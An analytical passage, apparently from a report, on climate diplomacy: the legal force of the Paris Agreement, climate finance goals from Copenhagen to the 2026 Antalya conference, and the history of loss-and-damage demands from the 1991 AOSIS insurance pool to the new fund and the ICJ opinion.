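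Changing "shall" to "should" made less legal difference than the alarm suggests. Even with "shall", the United States could have chosen its own emissions target, and no other article obliged it to reach that target. But opponents in Congress would have had a good argument that Obama had bypassed them. With "should" in the text, he formally joined in September 2016, on the same day as China. Joining without Senate consent also made it easy to leave, and Donald Trump has taken the country out twice. But it isn't clear that Senate consent would have prevented this, since Trump is also withdrawing from the 1992 convention, which the Senate approved.

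### How much the pledges bind and what they add up to

The legal duties in the Paris Agreement are mostly duties to plan and to report.

| Subject | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a pledge and send in a new one every five years | Every party | "shall" |
| Take domestic measures with the aim of achieving it | Every party | "shall" |
| Report emissions and progress | Every party | "shall" |
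| Make each pledge stronger than the last | Every party | "will" |
| Set economy-wide absolute targets | Developed countries | "should" |
| Reach the level pledged | Nobody | No duty |

The Paris obligations are much weaker than Kyoto's. A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, whereas the committee that oversees compliance with Paris must be "non-punitive". Kyoto's penalty was less effective in practice than on paper, though. Canada was far above its target and left the protocol before the penalty applied. Compared with the convention, developing countries have heavier reporting duties under Paris and must take part in a cycle of pledges that the convention lacked.

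Parties have been slow to meet even their binding duties. They were required to submit pledges for 2035 to the UN during 2025, but only about a third had announced one by the end of September that year, according to Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming says UN* (2025). By the autumn of 2026, about two thirds had done so.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up the pledges every year. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the main results of the latest count. If every country fully carried out its pledge, world emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. They would have to fall by 45% to stay on the lowest path UNEP still considers possible, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The pledges would lead to about 2.6°C by the end of the century, and current policies to 2.8°C.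 Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) separately estimates 2.6°C for the targets and 2.7°C for policies.

The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes for the path back to 1.5°C and 6 billion tonnes for staying below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. These shortfalls assume that developing countries carry out their conditional pledges, which depend on outside support, usually money. Without that support the gap is wider.

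A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries met their pledges. One of the report's authors told NDTV that the outlook had worsened mainly because the United States left the agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards. UNEP now counts current American policies in place of the American pledge. One government's exit can therefore undo a fair part of what the others have promised, and no rule in the agreement prevents it.

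The totals do not show what Paris achieved, since nobody knows what emissions would have been without it. Warming projections at the time of the conference were clearly higher than they are now, at well above 3°C for the policies then in force. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have cut emissions, but it also finds that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels would have spread to some extent with or without a treaty.

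### Two readings of the six years

The parties were due to reach an agreement at Copenhagen in December 2009 but did not adopt one until Paris in December 2015. On one reading, the division of countries into two lists in 1992 caused this six-year delay and also prevented a binding treaty. The timing partly supports this view. The parties had a workable design in 2009, with pledges from every large emitter and money for poorer countries, and Paris has essentially the same design. In between, they argued over whether Kyoto would continue, whether a new agreement could bind China and India, and whether to mention equity. The Durban compromise also put off the new agreement's start until 2020. On the binding treaty, Japan and some others might have taken new Kyoto targets if the large developing countries had accepted limits too.

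Defenders of the Paris design reply that universal membership required self-chosen pledges, and that the parties would have ended up with them however countries were listed. Their main evidence is the conduct of the United States, which was the most prominent advocate of such pledges in 2009, when it lacked the Senate votes for anything stronger. In Paris it insisted on removing "shall" a year after China had announced a target, so China's exemption can hardly explain why it refused the word. China and India had their own objections to binding targets, and both opposed a new protocol in Copenhagen. Another point in favour of the pledges is that the Paris Agreement, which needed 55 parties with 55% of world emissions, took effect in less than eleven months, while Kyoto took more than seven years.

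The first reading is more convincing about the lost years than about the binding treaty, but it overstates the delay, because the 2010 pledges were in place while the parties negotiated. Only the framework around them, with its five-year cycle and common reporting rules, came late. China's position also shifted for reasons that had little to do with the talks, such as the smog in its cities. An agreement without annexes in 2009 would still have needed China to name a peak year for its emissions, and it is uncertain whether the government would have done so then.

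Bodansky suspected in early 2010 that the Copenhagen Accord might be "the high-water mark of the climate change regime for some time to come". He was wrong about legal form, because the Paris Agreement is a treaty and the Accord was not. He was closer on the size of the cuts, because every government still sets its own figure. Governments could always have made a treaty that bound only willing countries, as they did for the second Kyoto period.

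## Climate finance: from the $100 billion promise to the Antalya conference

Many developing countries made part of their Paris pledges conditional on outside money. They could already hold rich countries to the $100 billion a year by 2020 promised in the Copenhagen Accord. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, had suggested about that amount in the summer of 2009. On the second-last day of the Copenhagen conference, Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, announced American support for the sum on condition that China and other large emitters let outsiders check their emission cuts. The figure was political, and nobody had derived it from a count of what developing countries needed. The parties adopted it as a formal goal in Cancún in 2010.

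### What counted towards the $100 billion

The accord allowed the money to come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral". It left open whether a loan counted as much as a grant, how much of a private investment a government could claim, and whether donors could relabel aid they had already planned. The convention's phrase "new and additional" didn't help, because the parties had never agreed on a baseline for measuring what was additional.

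The donors asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to count the money. The OECD adds up four streams: the aid and loans that rich governments give directly, the part of development banks' lending that it attributes to those governments, export credits, and the private investment that public money has drawn in. It counts loans at face value. By this method the total was $52.4 billion in 2013, $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. It first passed the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late, at $115.9 billion, and the OECD published that result only in May 2024. The donors had fallen short by about $27 billion over 2020 and 2021, and the 2022 surplus made up a little over half of that.

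Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, puts the true value for 2022 at between $28 billion and $35 billion. To reach the lower figure, it leaves out private investment and export credits, and counts only part of a project's cost where climate is one aim among several, as with a road that also has better drainage. It also counts only the gift within a loan. Suppose a donor lends $10 million for ten years at 2% interest, with the principal due at the end, when it could have earned 5% elsewhere. The repayments are worth about $7.7 million today, so the gift is about $2.3 million. The OECD would record $10 million. The treatment of loans matters a great deal because they made up 69% of the public money in 2022, and grants only 28%.

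The dispute over method predates Oxfam's estimate. In 2015 India's finance ministry rejected an OECD figure of $62 billion for 2014 and accepted only about $2 billion, the amount that dedicated climate funds had paid out. This was a very strict test because it excluded all bilateral grants.

The OECD's count is the fairer test of the promise as worded, because donors promised to "mobilise" money and a loan does that. But the convention also obliges rich countries to cover the extra cost of cleaner choices, and a country that must repay a loan with interest has covered most of that cost itself. Oxfam's count comes closer to measuring what donors gave up. The vague wording made the goal easier to accept in 2009, and the two sides have argued ever since about whether it was met.

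### Article 9 and the missing number

Developing countries wanted the Paris Agreement itself to specify a sum for climate finance. The United States would not accept one, for much the same reason that it rejected the word "shall" in the sentence on emission targets. Congress controls American spending, and Republican majorities in both houses opposed paying into the climate funds.

The parties put the $100 billion figure in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement. That decision does not bind states as a treaty does. In it, developed countries said they intended to continue the existing goal through 2025, and all parties agreed to set a new goal before 2025 "from a floor of" $100 billion a year.

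The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide money to developing countries but does not set an amount. Under Article 9.1, they "shall provide" financial resources "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". The reference to existing obligations made "shall" acceptable to the United States, because the Senate had approved those obligations in 1992. Article 9.2 encourages other countries to contribute voluntarily. Under Article 9.3, developed countries "should continue to take the lead" in mobilising money from many sources.

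Most later disputes have been about the difference between providing money and mobilising it. To provide money, a government has to spend or lend from its own budget. It can mobilise money by guaranteeing a private bank's loan. Developing countries hold that Article 9.1 imposes a legal duty that meeting a mobilisation target cannot fulfil. At Antalya the G77 repeated that rich countries are "under the legal obligation" to provide finance, according to *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* (Raman 2026), a report for the Third World Network. Rich countries prefer to read the article as a whole, because its other paragraphs bring in private investors and new donors.

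### Agenda fights in Bonn

Each June the parties hold preparatory talks in Bonn, where they also need consensus on the agenda. In 2023 the EU and others wanted an item on a programme for faster emission cuts. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes India, China, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, responded by proposing one on increasing rich countries' financial support. Neither side would accept the other's item alone. The talks opened on 5 June, but the parties did not adopt an agenda until the evening of 14 June, one day before the close, when they agreed to drop both items.

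In June 2025 Bolivia, again on behalf of the Like-Minded group, proposed agenda items on carrying out Article 9.1 and on trade measures such as the EU's carbon charge on imports. The parties adopted the agenda late on the second day, after the chairs promised separate consultations on finance.

Disputes over the agenda have taken less time from negotiations than they appear to. In 2023 delegates had no agreed agenda for nine days, but they negotiated most subjects provisionally during that time. In 2025 they lost about a day and a half of formal meetings. The parties adopted the June 2026 agenda on the first day, according to IISD (2026), but on many items they still could not agree to send any document on to Antalya.

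Finance was still in dispute that June. The parties had created a work programme on climate finance, and the G77 protested that the draft agenda for Antalya left it out. Down To Earth (2026) reported that the group feared the programme would become a "talk shop" that met only in Bonn and never reached ministers.

### Baku: $300 billion

Countries were due to set the new goal at COP29 in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year, including several hundred billion in public money from rich countries. The EU and other donors did not propose a figure until late in the conference. They also wanted richer developing countries, above all China and the Gulf states, to contribute. Donald Trump had won the American election six days before the talks began, so negotiators expected the United States, the largest donor economy, to stop paying.

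On the last scheduled day, the Azerbaijani presidency proposed $250 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries rejected it, and the next afternoon delegates from the least developed countries and the small island states walked out of a meeting with the presidency. They wanted guaranteed minimum shares of the money for their countries, and complained that nobody had consulted them properly. They came back, and the final offer rose to $300 billion, without the guaranteed shares.

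The conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, declared the text adopted in the early hours of 24 November, although India's delegate, Chandni Raina, had asked to speak before he did so. When she spoke afterwards, she called the document an "optical illusion", said that India opposed its adoption, and complained that the process was stage-managed. Cuba, Bolivia and Nigeria also attacked the sum, but the decision stood. As in Cancún and Doha, the chair had decided how much weight to give an objection, and this time developing countries lost the chance to hold out for more.

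The parties agreed that developed countries would "take the lead" in reaching at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and they called on "all actors" to raise finance from public and private sources to $1.3 trillion a year by the same date. No one in particular is obliged to provide the larger sum. The smaller sum is less than triple the old goal after inflation, since at 2% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $240 billion bought in 2024. The counting rules are also looser. Countries may count everything the development banks lend for climate purposes, whereas the OECD had counted only the part attributed to rich members. The banks expected that by 2030 they would provide $120 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries and draw in another $65 billion from private investors, which together would cover more than 60% of the $300 billion goal.

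A group of economists led by Amar Bhattacharya, Vera Songwe and Nicholas Stern had estimated that developed countries should reach $300 billion by 2030 and $390 billion by 2035. The agreed figure was well below that, but it isn't clear that waiting would have helped. Many delegates from poor countries seem to have accepted a low figure because they expected an even lower one after Trump took office.

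The Baku conference doesn't fit the claim that demands for money stall agreements, since the parties met their deadline. But they weakened the agreement, mostly by setting a later date for the target and broadening the definition of what counts towards it. Donors wanted richer developing countries to contribute too, but the agreement only invites those countries to do so voluntarily.

### Belém: tripling an unstated amount

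Developing countries raised the subject again a year later, at COP30 in Belém. Before the conference, countries and groups proposed at least eight extra agenda items, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The Brazilian presidency moved the contentious ones, including one on Article 9.1, into separate consultations so the other talks could begin on time. The G77 called the $300 billion insufficient in its opening statement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

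Brazil named the main political decision the Global Mutirão, after a Brazilian word for communal work. In it, the parties called for efforts to "at least triple" adaptation finance by 2035 and created a two-year work programme on climate finance.

The least developed countries had asked for the tripling by 2030, starting from the goal set at the Glasgow conference of 2021, where rich countries undertook to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level to about $40 billion a year by 2025. Three times that is $120 billion. But the Belém decision has no base year, so a donor may start from a lower number. allAfrica's *COP31 to Propose $120 Billion Adaptation Finance Target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate that even a tripling would cover only 20–29% of developing countries' adaptation needs, which UNEP puts at $305 billion a year by 2035. That is between $61 billion and $88 billion, so the choice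 of starting point could cut the promise to about half of $120 billion. Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public adaptation finance in 2024.

The work programme was also a compromise. Bolivia, on behalf of the Like-Minded group, had proposed a programme on Article 9.1 alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *COP31 Finance Talks Stall as Developing Nations Seek Clear Rules* and the Third World Network. The parties instead agreed to discuss Article 9.1 "in the context of Article 9 as a whole", a phrase in the Brazilian draft of 21 November (Down To Earth, 2025). Each side could then claim that the programme was about the paragraph it preferred.

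### The United States leaves the treaty and its funds

The United States, the largest economy among the donors, had left the Paris Agreement by the time the parties met in Antalya. Trump ordered the exit on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That same month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which has not yet taken effect because the convention requires a year's notice.

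The Trump administration has also left the climate funds. In early 2025 it cancelled $4 billion in unpaid pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund under the convention, and a year later it gave up its seat on that fund's board. In March 2025 it withdrew from the board of the newer fund for loss and damage. The Biden administration had claimed more than $11 billion in international climate finance for 2024.

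During the Antalya conference the United States was therefore still bound by Article 4.3 of the convention, on finance, but no longer by Article 9 of the Paris Agreement. It could have objected to decisions under the convention but not to those under Paris, which included the finance programme and the longer of the two Antalya Pact texts.

The remaining donors have no rule for covering the American part because the $300 billion, like the $100 billion, is a collective goal without national shares. This helps explain why developing countries came to Antalya asking for a burden-sharing arrangement among Annex II countries, and why European governments, which would have had to pay more under one, asked for new contributors.

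### Antalya: a timetable for talking about money

The finance programme got onto the Antalya agenda over the EU's objection that Belém had not created a separate agenda item. India replied that Belém had. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme*, the African Group also wanted separate items on the tripling of adaptation finance and on trade measures. The presidency left both out, and the parties adopted the agenda on the opening day, 9 November.

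Negotiators then argued about how long the programme should run and what it was for. The EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Switzerland said Belém had settled the arrangements and the work should move into its second year. Developing countries wanted formal rules, a focus on Article 9.1 and talks until 2028. A draft of 14 November had 104 paragraphs and three possible timelines. Two days later Switzerland, New Zealand and the EU asked for "no text", according to *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026), which gives the Third World Network's view of the talks.

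On 19 November the presidency cut the draft from eleven pages to two. Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands* (2026) reported that the longer draft had 123 pairs of square brackets around disputed words, while the new one had a single pair around the whole text. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the cuts removed both the burden sharing among donors that developing countries wanted and the wider group of donors that rich countries wanted.

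The parties adopted the decision in close to that form. They will send in views by 28 February 2027, hold workshops, receive yearly reports from two co-chairs, and consider the matter in November 2027 and November 2028. The decision contains no new money, as the Lebanese news site Libnanews pointed out. Palmuu calls the outcome a "big win" for developing countries, because rich ones had resisted even the agenda item, but also reports that it "falls far short" of what the G77 wanted. Developing countries made a small gain, since they can now raise Article 9.1 at two more conferences, but the programme's terms require it to stay "non-punitive and non-prescriptive".

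The Belém call to triple adaptation finance did worse. The G77 asked for a base year and a path to 2035, arguing that developing countries cannot plan against a goal "without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking". Developed countries again proposed no text, according to *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (Hong, 2026), and wanted to handle the question within the Baku goal. The presidency took the $120 billion out of the draft Antalya Pact, and the parties left the tripling out of their decision on the global goal on adaptation. The Belém call still stands, but it has no base year. Countries pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which hopes to raise at least $1.2 billion over 2026–2029, according to a statement by the Delhi think tank CSE reported in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

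The conference presidency announced agreement on 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counted 46 decisions. The two numbers probably measure different things. The 46 include decisions under the convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and one agenda item can produce a decision under more than one of them. For example, the transfer of the Adaptation Fund from Kyoto to Paris concerns the members of both.

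The reports on just transition differ more. The term means protecting workers and communities who lose their livelihoods as countries give up fossil fuels, and the parties had agreed in Belém to develop a mechanism for it. Daily Sabah reported that in Antalya they set a timetable for the mechanism to start operating in 2027. CSE described the talks on starting the mechanism as deadlocked over its structure, mandate and financing, with discussions to resume in June 2027. Both accounts can be true if the parties agreed on a date but not on a design. Carbon Brief classed the result among the "fairly limited or procedural outcomes", which supports that reading. The parties did clearly agree to extend the existing just transition work programme by three years.

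### Who blocked what in Antalya

| Proposal | Who resisted it | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year for tripling adaptation finance | Developed countries | Left out | Hong |
| Rules for the finance programme | EU, Switzerland and New Zealand | Adopted in a short, procedural form | Palmuu |
| Decision on the programme for cutting emissions | Saudi Arabia and Russia | Carried over to the next session | Down To Earth |
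| Antalya Pact with a roadmap away from fossil fuels | Like-Minded group, Arab Group, African Group and others | Never put to the final meeting | Chatterjee and Kung |
| Antalya Pact without fossil-fuel wording | EU, Britain, Panama, Marshall Islands and others | Not adopted | Carbon Brief, Mail & Guardian |

The last two rows show the two sides of the same deadlock. The roadmap was a voluntary plan for moving away from fossil fuels, which Brazil had started as president of COP30 after the parties failed to agree on including it in the Belém decision. On the evening of 21 November, the EU and some small island and least developed countries told the presidency that they would reject a pact without it. Negotiators from several developing-country groups then told the Australian team that they could not join a consensus on any text containing voluntary initiatives. Chatterjee and Kung rely on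 unnamed sources for these meetings, but their main point matches the public record. The text the presidency issued the next day did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies refused it.

In a joint declaration, the EU also objected that the text put too much weight on carbon capture and risked going back on earlier pledges, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The EU did not accept that consensus justified adopting a weak outcome. A year earlier in Belém, it threatened to reject a text for similar reasons but then gave way.

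By that stage, the pact no longer specified an amount of money. The last full draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), dated 2 a.m. on 22 November, put the costs in developing countries' climate plans at $455–584 billion a year until 2030. It noted "with concern" the gap between needs and finance flows but gave no amount for closing it. The African Group complained about the missing baseline at the closing session.

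Many developing countries were still willing to adopt the pact, though they risked little by saying so because the EU's refusal had made it unlikely that anyone would hold them to it. But no group of developing countries is on record as having blocked the pact over finance, and Panama, the objector whose complaints included money, also wanted the fossil-fuel wording. Restoring the $120 billion would not have resolved the EU's objection. It might have won some African and least developed countries over to the roadmap, at a high cost to donors. It seems less likely to have swayed Saudi Arabia, which does not depend on adaptation aid and has a great deal of oil to sell.

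## Loss and damage: three decades from first proposal to a fund

The oldest distributive demand in the climate talks dates from 1991, when governments were still drafting the convention. Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), that industrialised countries should pay for what low-lying countries would lose to the rising sea. Robert Van Lierop, the alliance's first chair, put the idea forward. He was an American civil rights lawyer whom Vanuatu had recruited to represent it at the UN. He told Gabbatiss (2023) in *The Carbon Brief Interview* that the industrialised countries "didn't like that idea at all".

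### The 1991 insurance pool

AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) proposed an International Insurance Pool. Industrialised countries would pay compulsory contributions, and the most vulnerable islands and coastal countries could claim on the pool for losses from sea-level rise. AOSIS took its method of dividing the contributions from a 1963 Brussels convention whose members jointly top up compensation after a nuclear reactor accident.

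The contributors would first agree on a percentage of their combined gross national product (GNP), which fixed the total. Each country would then pay this part of it:

½ × (its share of the group's GNP) + ½ × (its share of the group's CO2 emissions)

Both shares came from the previous year's figures. A country with 40% of the group's GNP and 50% of its emissions would pay 45% of the bill, or $450 million towards a $1 billion pool.

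AOSIS argued that the formula would encourage rich countries to cut their emissions, but the incentive was weak. If the country in the example cut its emissions by a fifth and the others did nothing, its payment would fall to about $422 million, and the others would have to cover the difference. If they all cut by a fifth, nobody's share would change, and they would gain only because slower sea-level rise would delay the date when they had to start paying.

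The formula ignored past emissions, so Britain would have owed nothing extra for the coal it burned in the nineteenth century. An island would have had to show only that the sea had risen and done the damage, not whose emissions had caused it. In these respects the pool was much milder than developing countries' later claims for historical responsibility.

Contributors would also have paid nothing for the first ten years after the convention took effect. Their first payment would then fall due only if the sea was rising at an agreed rate. If it was not, the parties would check again every five years. Islands could claim starting a year after global and local sea levels had both passed agreed marks. The pool would never pay out more than it held, and it would not cover commercially insured property. It would cover land that people had to abandon, while a separate climate fund would pay for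 sea walls. AOSIS calculated that money invested at a real interest rate of 5% would grow to 4.3 times its value in thirty years, so a modest early payment could meet large claims later.

However, the alliance's text left the most contentious numbers blank, including the percentage of GNP and the sea-level triggers. It proposed to value a lost homeland, as opposed to the buildings on it, by "formulae to be agreed".

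In the draft convention printed by the United Nations (1991), the insurance pool appears as an annex in square brackets, which marked disputed text. The annex survived until the last negotiating session, in New York in May 1992. According to United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, negotiators then removed every annex on matters of substance because they had too little time before the Rio summit to settle the details, and because some governments thought the convention should not contain detailed mechanisms. All that remained of the pool was the mention of insurance in Article 4.8.

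There was too little time before Rio to settle everything the islands had left open, but that doesn't explain why the rich countries showed no interest in settling it afterwards, when there was plenty of time. Van Lierop's account of their hostility fits the next two decades better.

### The walkout in Warsaw

AOSIS (2012) raised the idea again, asking the Doha conference for a mechanism that would provide insurance for extreme weather, compensation for slow damage such as sea-level rise, and risk management. Sea-level rise had moved from insurance to compensation, which makes sense because insurance suits events that may not happen, and by then the sea was certain to rise. In another submission, AOSIS asked for contributions to reflect historical responsibility, which the 1991 formula had left out. The parties in Doha promised that COP19 would create "institutional arrangements, such as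 an international mechanism".

COP19 opened in Warsaw on 11 November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed thousands of people in the Philippines. The G77 wanted loss and damage to become a third pillar of the convention, beside cutting emissions and adapting, with its own funding. Rich countries wanted to keep it within adaptation and discuss it only after 2015, according to Down To Earth's *UN climate talks*. One reason, according to a leaked American paper, was that a third pillar would mean "focusing on blame and liability" (quoted in IPS's *G77 Walk-out at COP19 as Rich Countries Use Delaying Tactics*, 2013). During a night session, Norway proposed moving the subject out of the climate convention and into the UN's talks on sustainable development. At about four in the morning on 20 November, the Bolivian negotiator Juan Hoffmaister, who spoke for the G77, walked out.

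The 2013 Warsaw conference is the best place to look for evidence that loss and damage held up an agreement on emissions, because governments were also preparing the 2015 agreement there. KFF's *Developing Countries Stage Protest At U.N. Climate Talks* quotes the New York Times as saying the dispute was "threatening to torpedo" the conference. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *133 Developing Nations Walk Out of Climate Talks over Compensation* (2013) quotes a G77 delegate who told The Hindu that "everything clears together or nothing moves at all".

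The G77 did not carry out the threat. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–23 November 2013* (2013) records that the group preparing the 2015 agreement began its closing meeting two days late, but this was because its members were still arguing over the word "commitments" and over whether to attach a list of topics for the new agreement. On the last day Russia complained that this quarrel was holding the other decisions, including the one on loss and damage, "hostage". When the Polish president of the conference spoke of "a package", the G77 asked him to confirm that the parties would consider each decision separately. In the first week, Japan had replaced its 2020 target with one that allowed its emissions to rise 3.1% above their 1990 level, because nearly all its nuclear reactors had shut down after the Fukushima accident.

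The final argument over loss and damage was about the word "under", which the draft used to place the new mechanism within the adaptation framework that the parties had agreed in Cancún. Zhenyan Zhu, writing in the magazine *Third World Resurgence*, describes how the G77 and the United States fought over the word in the closing hours. It stayed, and in exchange the G77 got a review of the mechanism in 2016 and a passage in the preamble that distinguished loss and damage from adaptation.

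The Warsaw international mechanism has an executive committee that collects knowledge, brings organisations together and makes recommendations. The mechanism is also supposed to enhance "action and support", but it was created without a fund, and the parties only "requested" that developed countries provide money.

### Paris and the exclusion of liability

The least developed countries and small island states went to the 2015 Paris conference insisting on a separate provision for loss and damage, as Burkett (2016) explains in *Reading Between the Red Lines*. The developed countries, above all the United States, would not accept any wording that might lead to liability and compensation.

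The Paris Agreement covers loss and damage in its own article, Article 8, separate from the one on adaptation. But in paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, the parties agreed that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Most developed states had little interest in making financial claims easier, according to *Article 8 of the Paris Agreement*, a legal study.

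Paragraph 51 concerns only Article 8, so a state that wanted compensation could still rely on the general rules of international law, which require a state that breaks an obligation to repair the harm. Several Pacific states declared when they joined the agreement that they were not giving up any rights under those rules.

The American position has changed little since. In January 2023, two months after agreeing to a fund, John Kerry told Warner (2023) that the United States would not accept "some imposed standard of liability". He was willing to pay for disaster relief, which a government can stop at any time.

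### From refusal in Glasgow to agreement in Sharm el-Sheikh

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the G77 proposed a facility to pay for loss and damage. The United States and the EU refused, and the parties agreed instead to hold talks about funding, called the Glasgow Dialogue, until 2024. In 2022, at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, the United States and the EU accepted a fund.

The best-known explanation for the fund's creation is the flooding in Pakistan in the summer of 2022, which killed more than 1,700 people and caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses. Pakistan chaired the G77 that year, so the group's spokespeople came from the country that had just flooded. The floods surely helped, but Typhoon Haiyan had killed more people and led only to a committee.

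Other conditions had also changed. The parties put funding for loss and damage on the formal agenda for the first time, on the understanding that the result would not involve liability or compensation, which removed the main American legal objection before the talks began. The G77 stayed united, although its richer members had little to gain from a fund for the most vulnerable countries. The EU made the decisive move on the evening of 17 November, when its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to support a fund. The United States, which by then would have been nearly alone in blocking it, agreed two days later. Agreement was also easier because no government had to promise a particular sum.

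The EU did try to trade the fund for emission cuts. Timmermans wanted governments to agree that world emissions should peak before 2025 and to reduce the use of all fossil fuels, not just coal as in the Glasgow text. He also wanted a wider group of donors. The EU won neither of its demands on emissions, and the main decision largely repeated the Glasgow wording on coal. The parties did limit the fund to "particularly vulnerable" developing countries but left the choice of contributors to a committee.

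Some European ministers saw this as paying for the fund and getting nothing back, and the small islands were disappointed too. But emission cuts were hardly traded away for money. About 80 countries supported a reduction in all fossil fuels, including India, which had proposed it, and many of the islands that had asked for the fund. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed it, but they did not stand to receive the fund's money and would have had the same reason to object without it. The EU had tried to use the fund to win a concession from the G77 as a whole, but the islands could not make one on behalf of the oil exporters. A more serious complaint is that negotiating the fund took up the ministers' last days, when they might have put more pressure on the oil exporters.

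The committee spent much of 2023 arguing over whether the World Bank should host the fund. The United States wanted the Bank, and developing countries distrusted it because donors dominate its board. Developing countries accepted it as an interim host a few weeks before COP28 in Dubai, where the parties approved the fund's rules on the opening day, 30 November. Contributions are voluntary. The United Arab Emirates, a non-Annex I country, pledged $100 million, the same as Germany, and the United States pledged $17.5 million. Two weeks later the parties called for the first time for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Settling the fund early had given the hosts a success and left more time to negotiate emissions. Dubai is therefore evidence against the idea that paying for damage crowds out agreement on emissions, though it is consistent with the complaint that leaving the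 fund unsettled crowds it out.

### What the fund has paid

The fund, formally the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), gives only grants, of $5–20 million each in the first round, according to Ekonomim's *İklim Kayıp ve Zarar Fonu’ndan 250 milyon dolarlık ilk destek* (2025). FRLD's *The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage Launches Call for Funding* (2025) announced that countries could apply for six months from 15 December 2025. The fund's board met in Manila in July 2026 and found that requests far exceeded the money available (FRLD, 2026).

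| | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $768 million | 2025 |
| Paid in | $321 million | 2025 |
| Set aside for the first grants | $342 million | July 2026 |
| Requested, in 176 applications | About $2.8 billion | July 2026 |
| Approved for any country | Nothing | Antalya, November 2026 |

The board had first set aside $250 million and raised the sum because of the demand. The new sum covers about 12% of what countries asked for and would be enough for 21 projects at the average request of roughly $16 million. The board also postponed its decisions until a meeting in December 2026 so that it could assess all the requests. Delegates in Antalya could therefore review the fund's progress, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, but not any results on the ground.

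The Loss and Damage Collaboration, a network of campaign groups and researchers, puts developing countries' needs at about $400 billion a year. Estimates vary widely depending on what they include, but even a tenth of that amount would be about fifty times everything pledged by 2025. The American withdrawal from the board cost the fund little money because the American pledge was small. The larger effect is that the fund has to raise new contributions without the richest country.

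The small sums have also divided developing countries. The board reserved at least half of the first round for small islands and the least developed countries, categories that exclude countries such as Pakistan. Ekonomim reported that rich countries wanted this share to be a guaranteed minimum, while most developing countries did not want it to be binding. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has proposed global levies on flights, shipping and fossil-fuel production. Such levies would bring back compulsory payments, a feature of the 1991 pool that every later agreement has left out.

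### The court's opinion on reparation

Vanuatu also led the campaign, started by law students in the Pacific, to take the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The judges gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

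The judges held that states have duties to prevent serious harm to the climate under customary law, which binds all states, as well as under the climate treaties. Governments write their own Paris pledges, but they must take due care and aim as high as they can. A state that breaches these duties must stop and, where the conditions are met, make full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, if possible, or paying compensation. The claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its own loss. The judges thought this harder to show for climate damage than for local pollution, but not impossible. They also rejected several large emitters' argument that the climate treaties replace the general rules on state responsibility. Paragraph 51 of the Paris decision therefore doesn't protect a state from claims under those rules.

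The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not find any particular state in breach or put a figure on any loss. An island state that wanted compensation would need to bring its own case, and it could do so only against a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction. The United States and China do not accept it in general.

The opinion has had little visible effect on the bargaining so far. At the Belém conference four months later, loss and damage received little attention compared with previous years, according to World Resources Institute (2025). The parties reviewed the Warsaw mechanism, commissioned a regular report on the state of loss and damage, and gave the fund guidance that linked it to the $300 billion goal. Compensation was not among the main disputes in Antalya either. The opinion gives the islands an alternative to the talks, and a real chance of losing in court could in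 time make rich governments more generous. It could also make them more careful about what they sign, since many of them accepted the fund because it had nothing to do with liability.

### What the demand delayed

Demands over loss and damage did not delay any of the main climate agreements. Governments dropped the insurance pool, which let them open the convention for signature at Rio on schedule, and they reached the Paris compromise within the two weeks of the conference. The demands probably helped the Paris Agreement, since Article 8 gave the most vulnerable countries a reason to support a text whose emission pledges were too weak to protect them.

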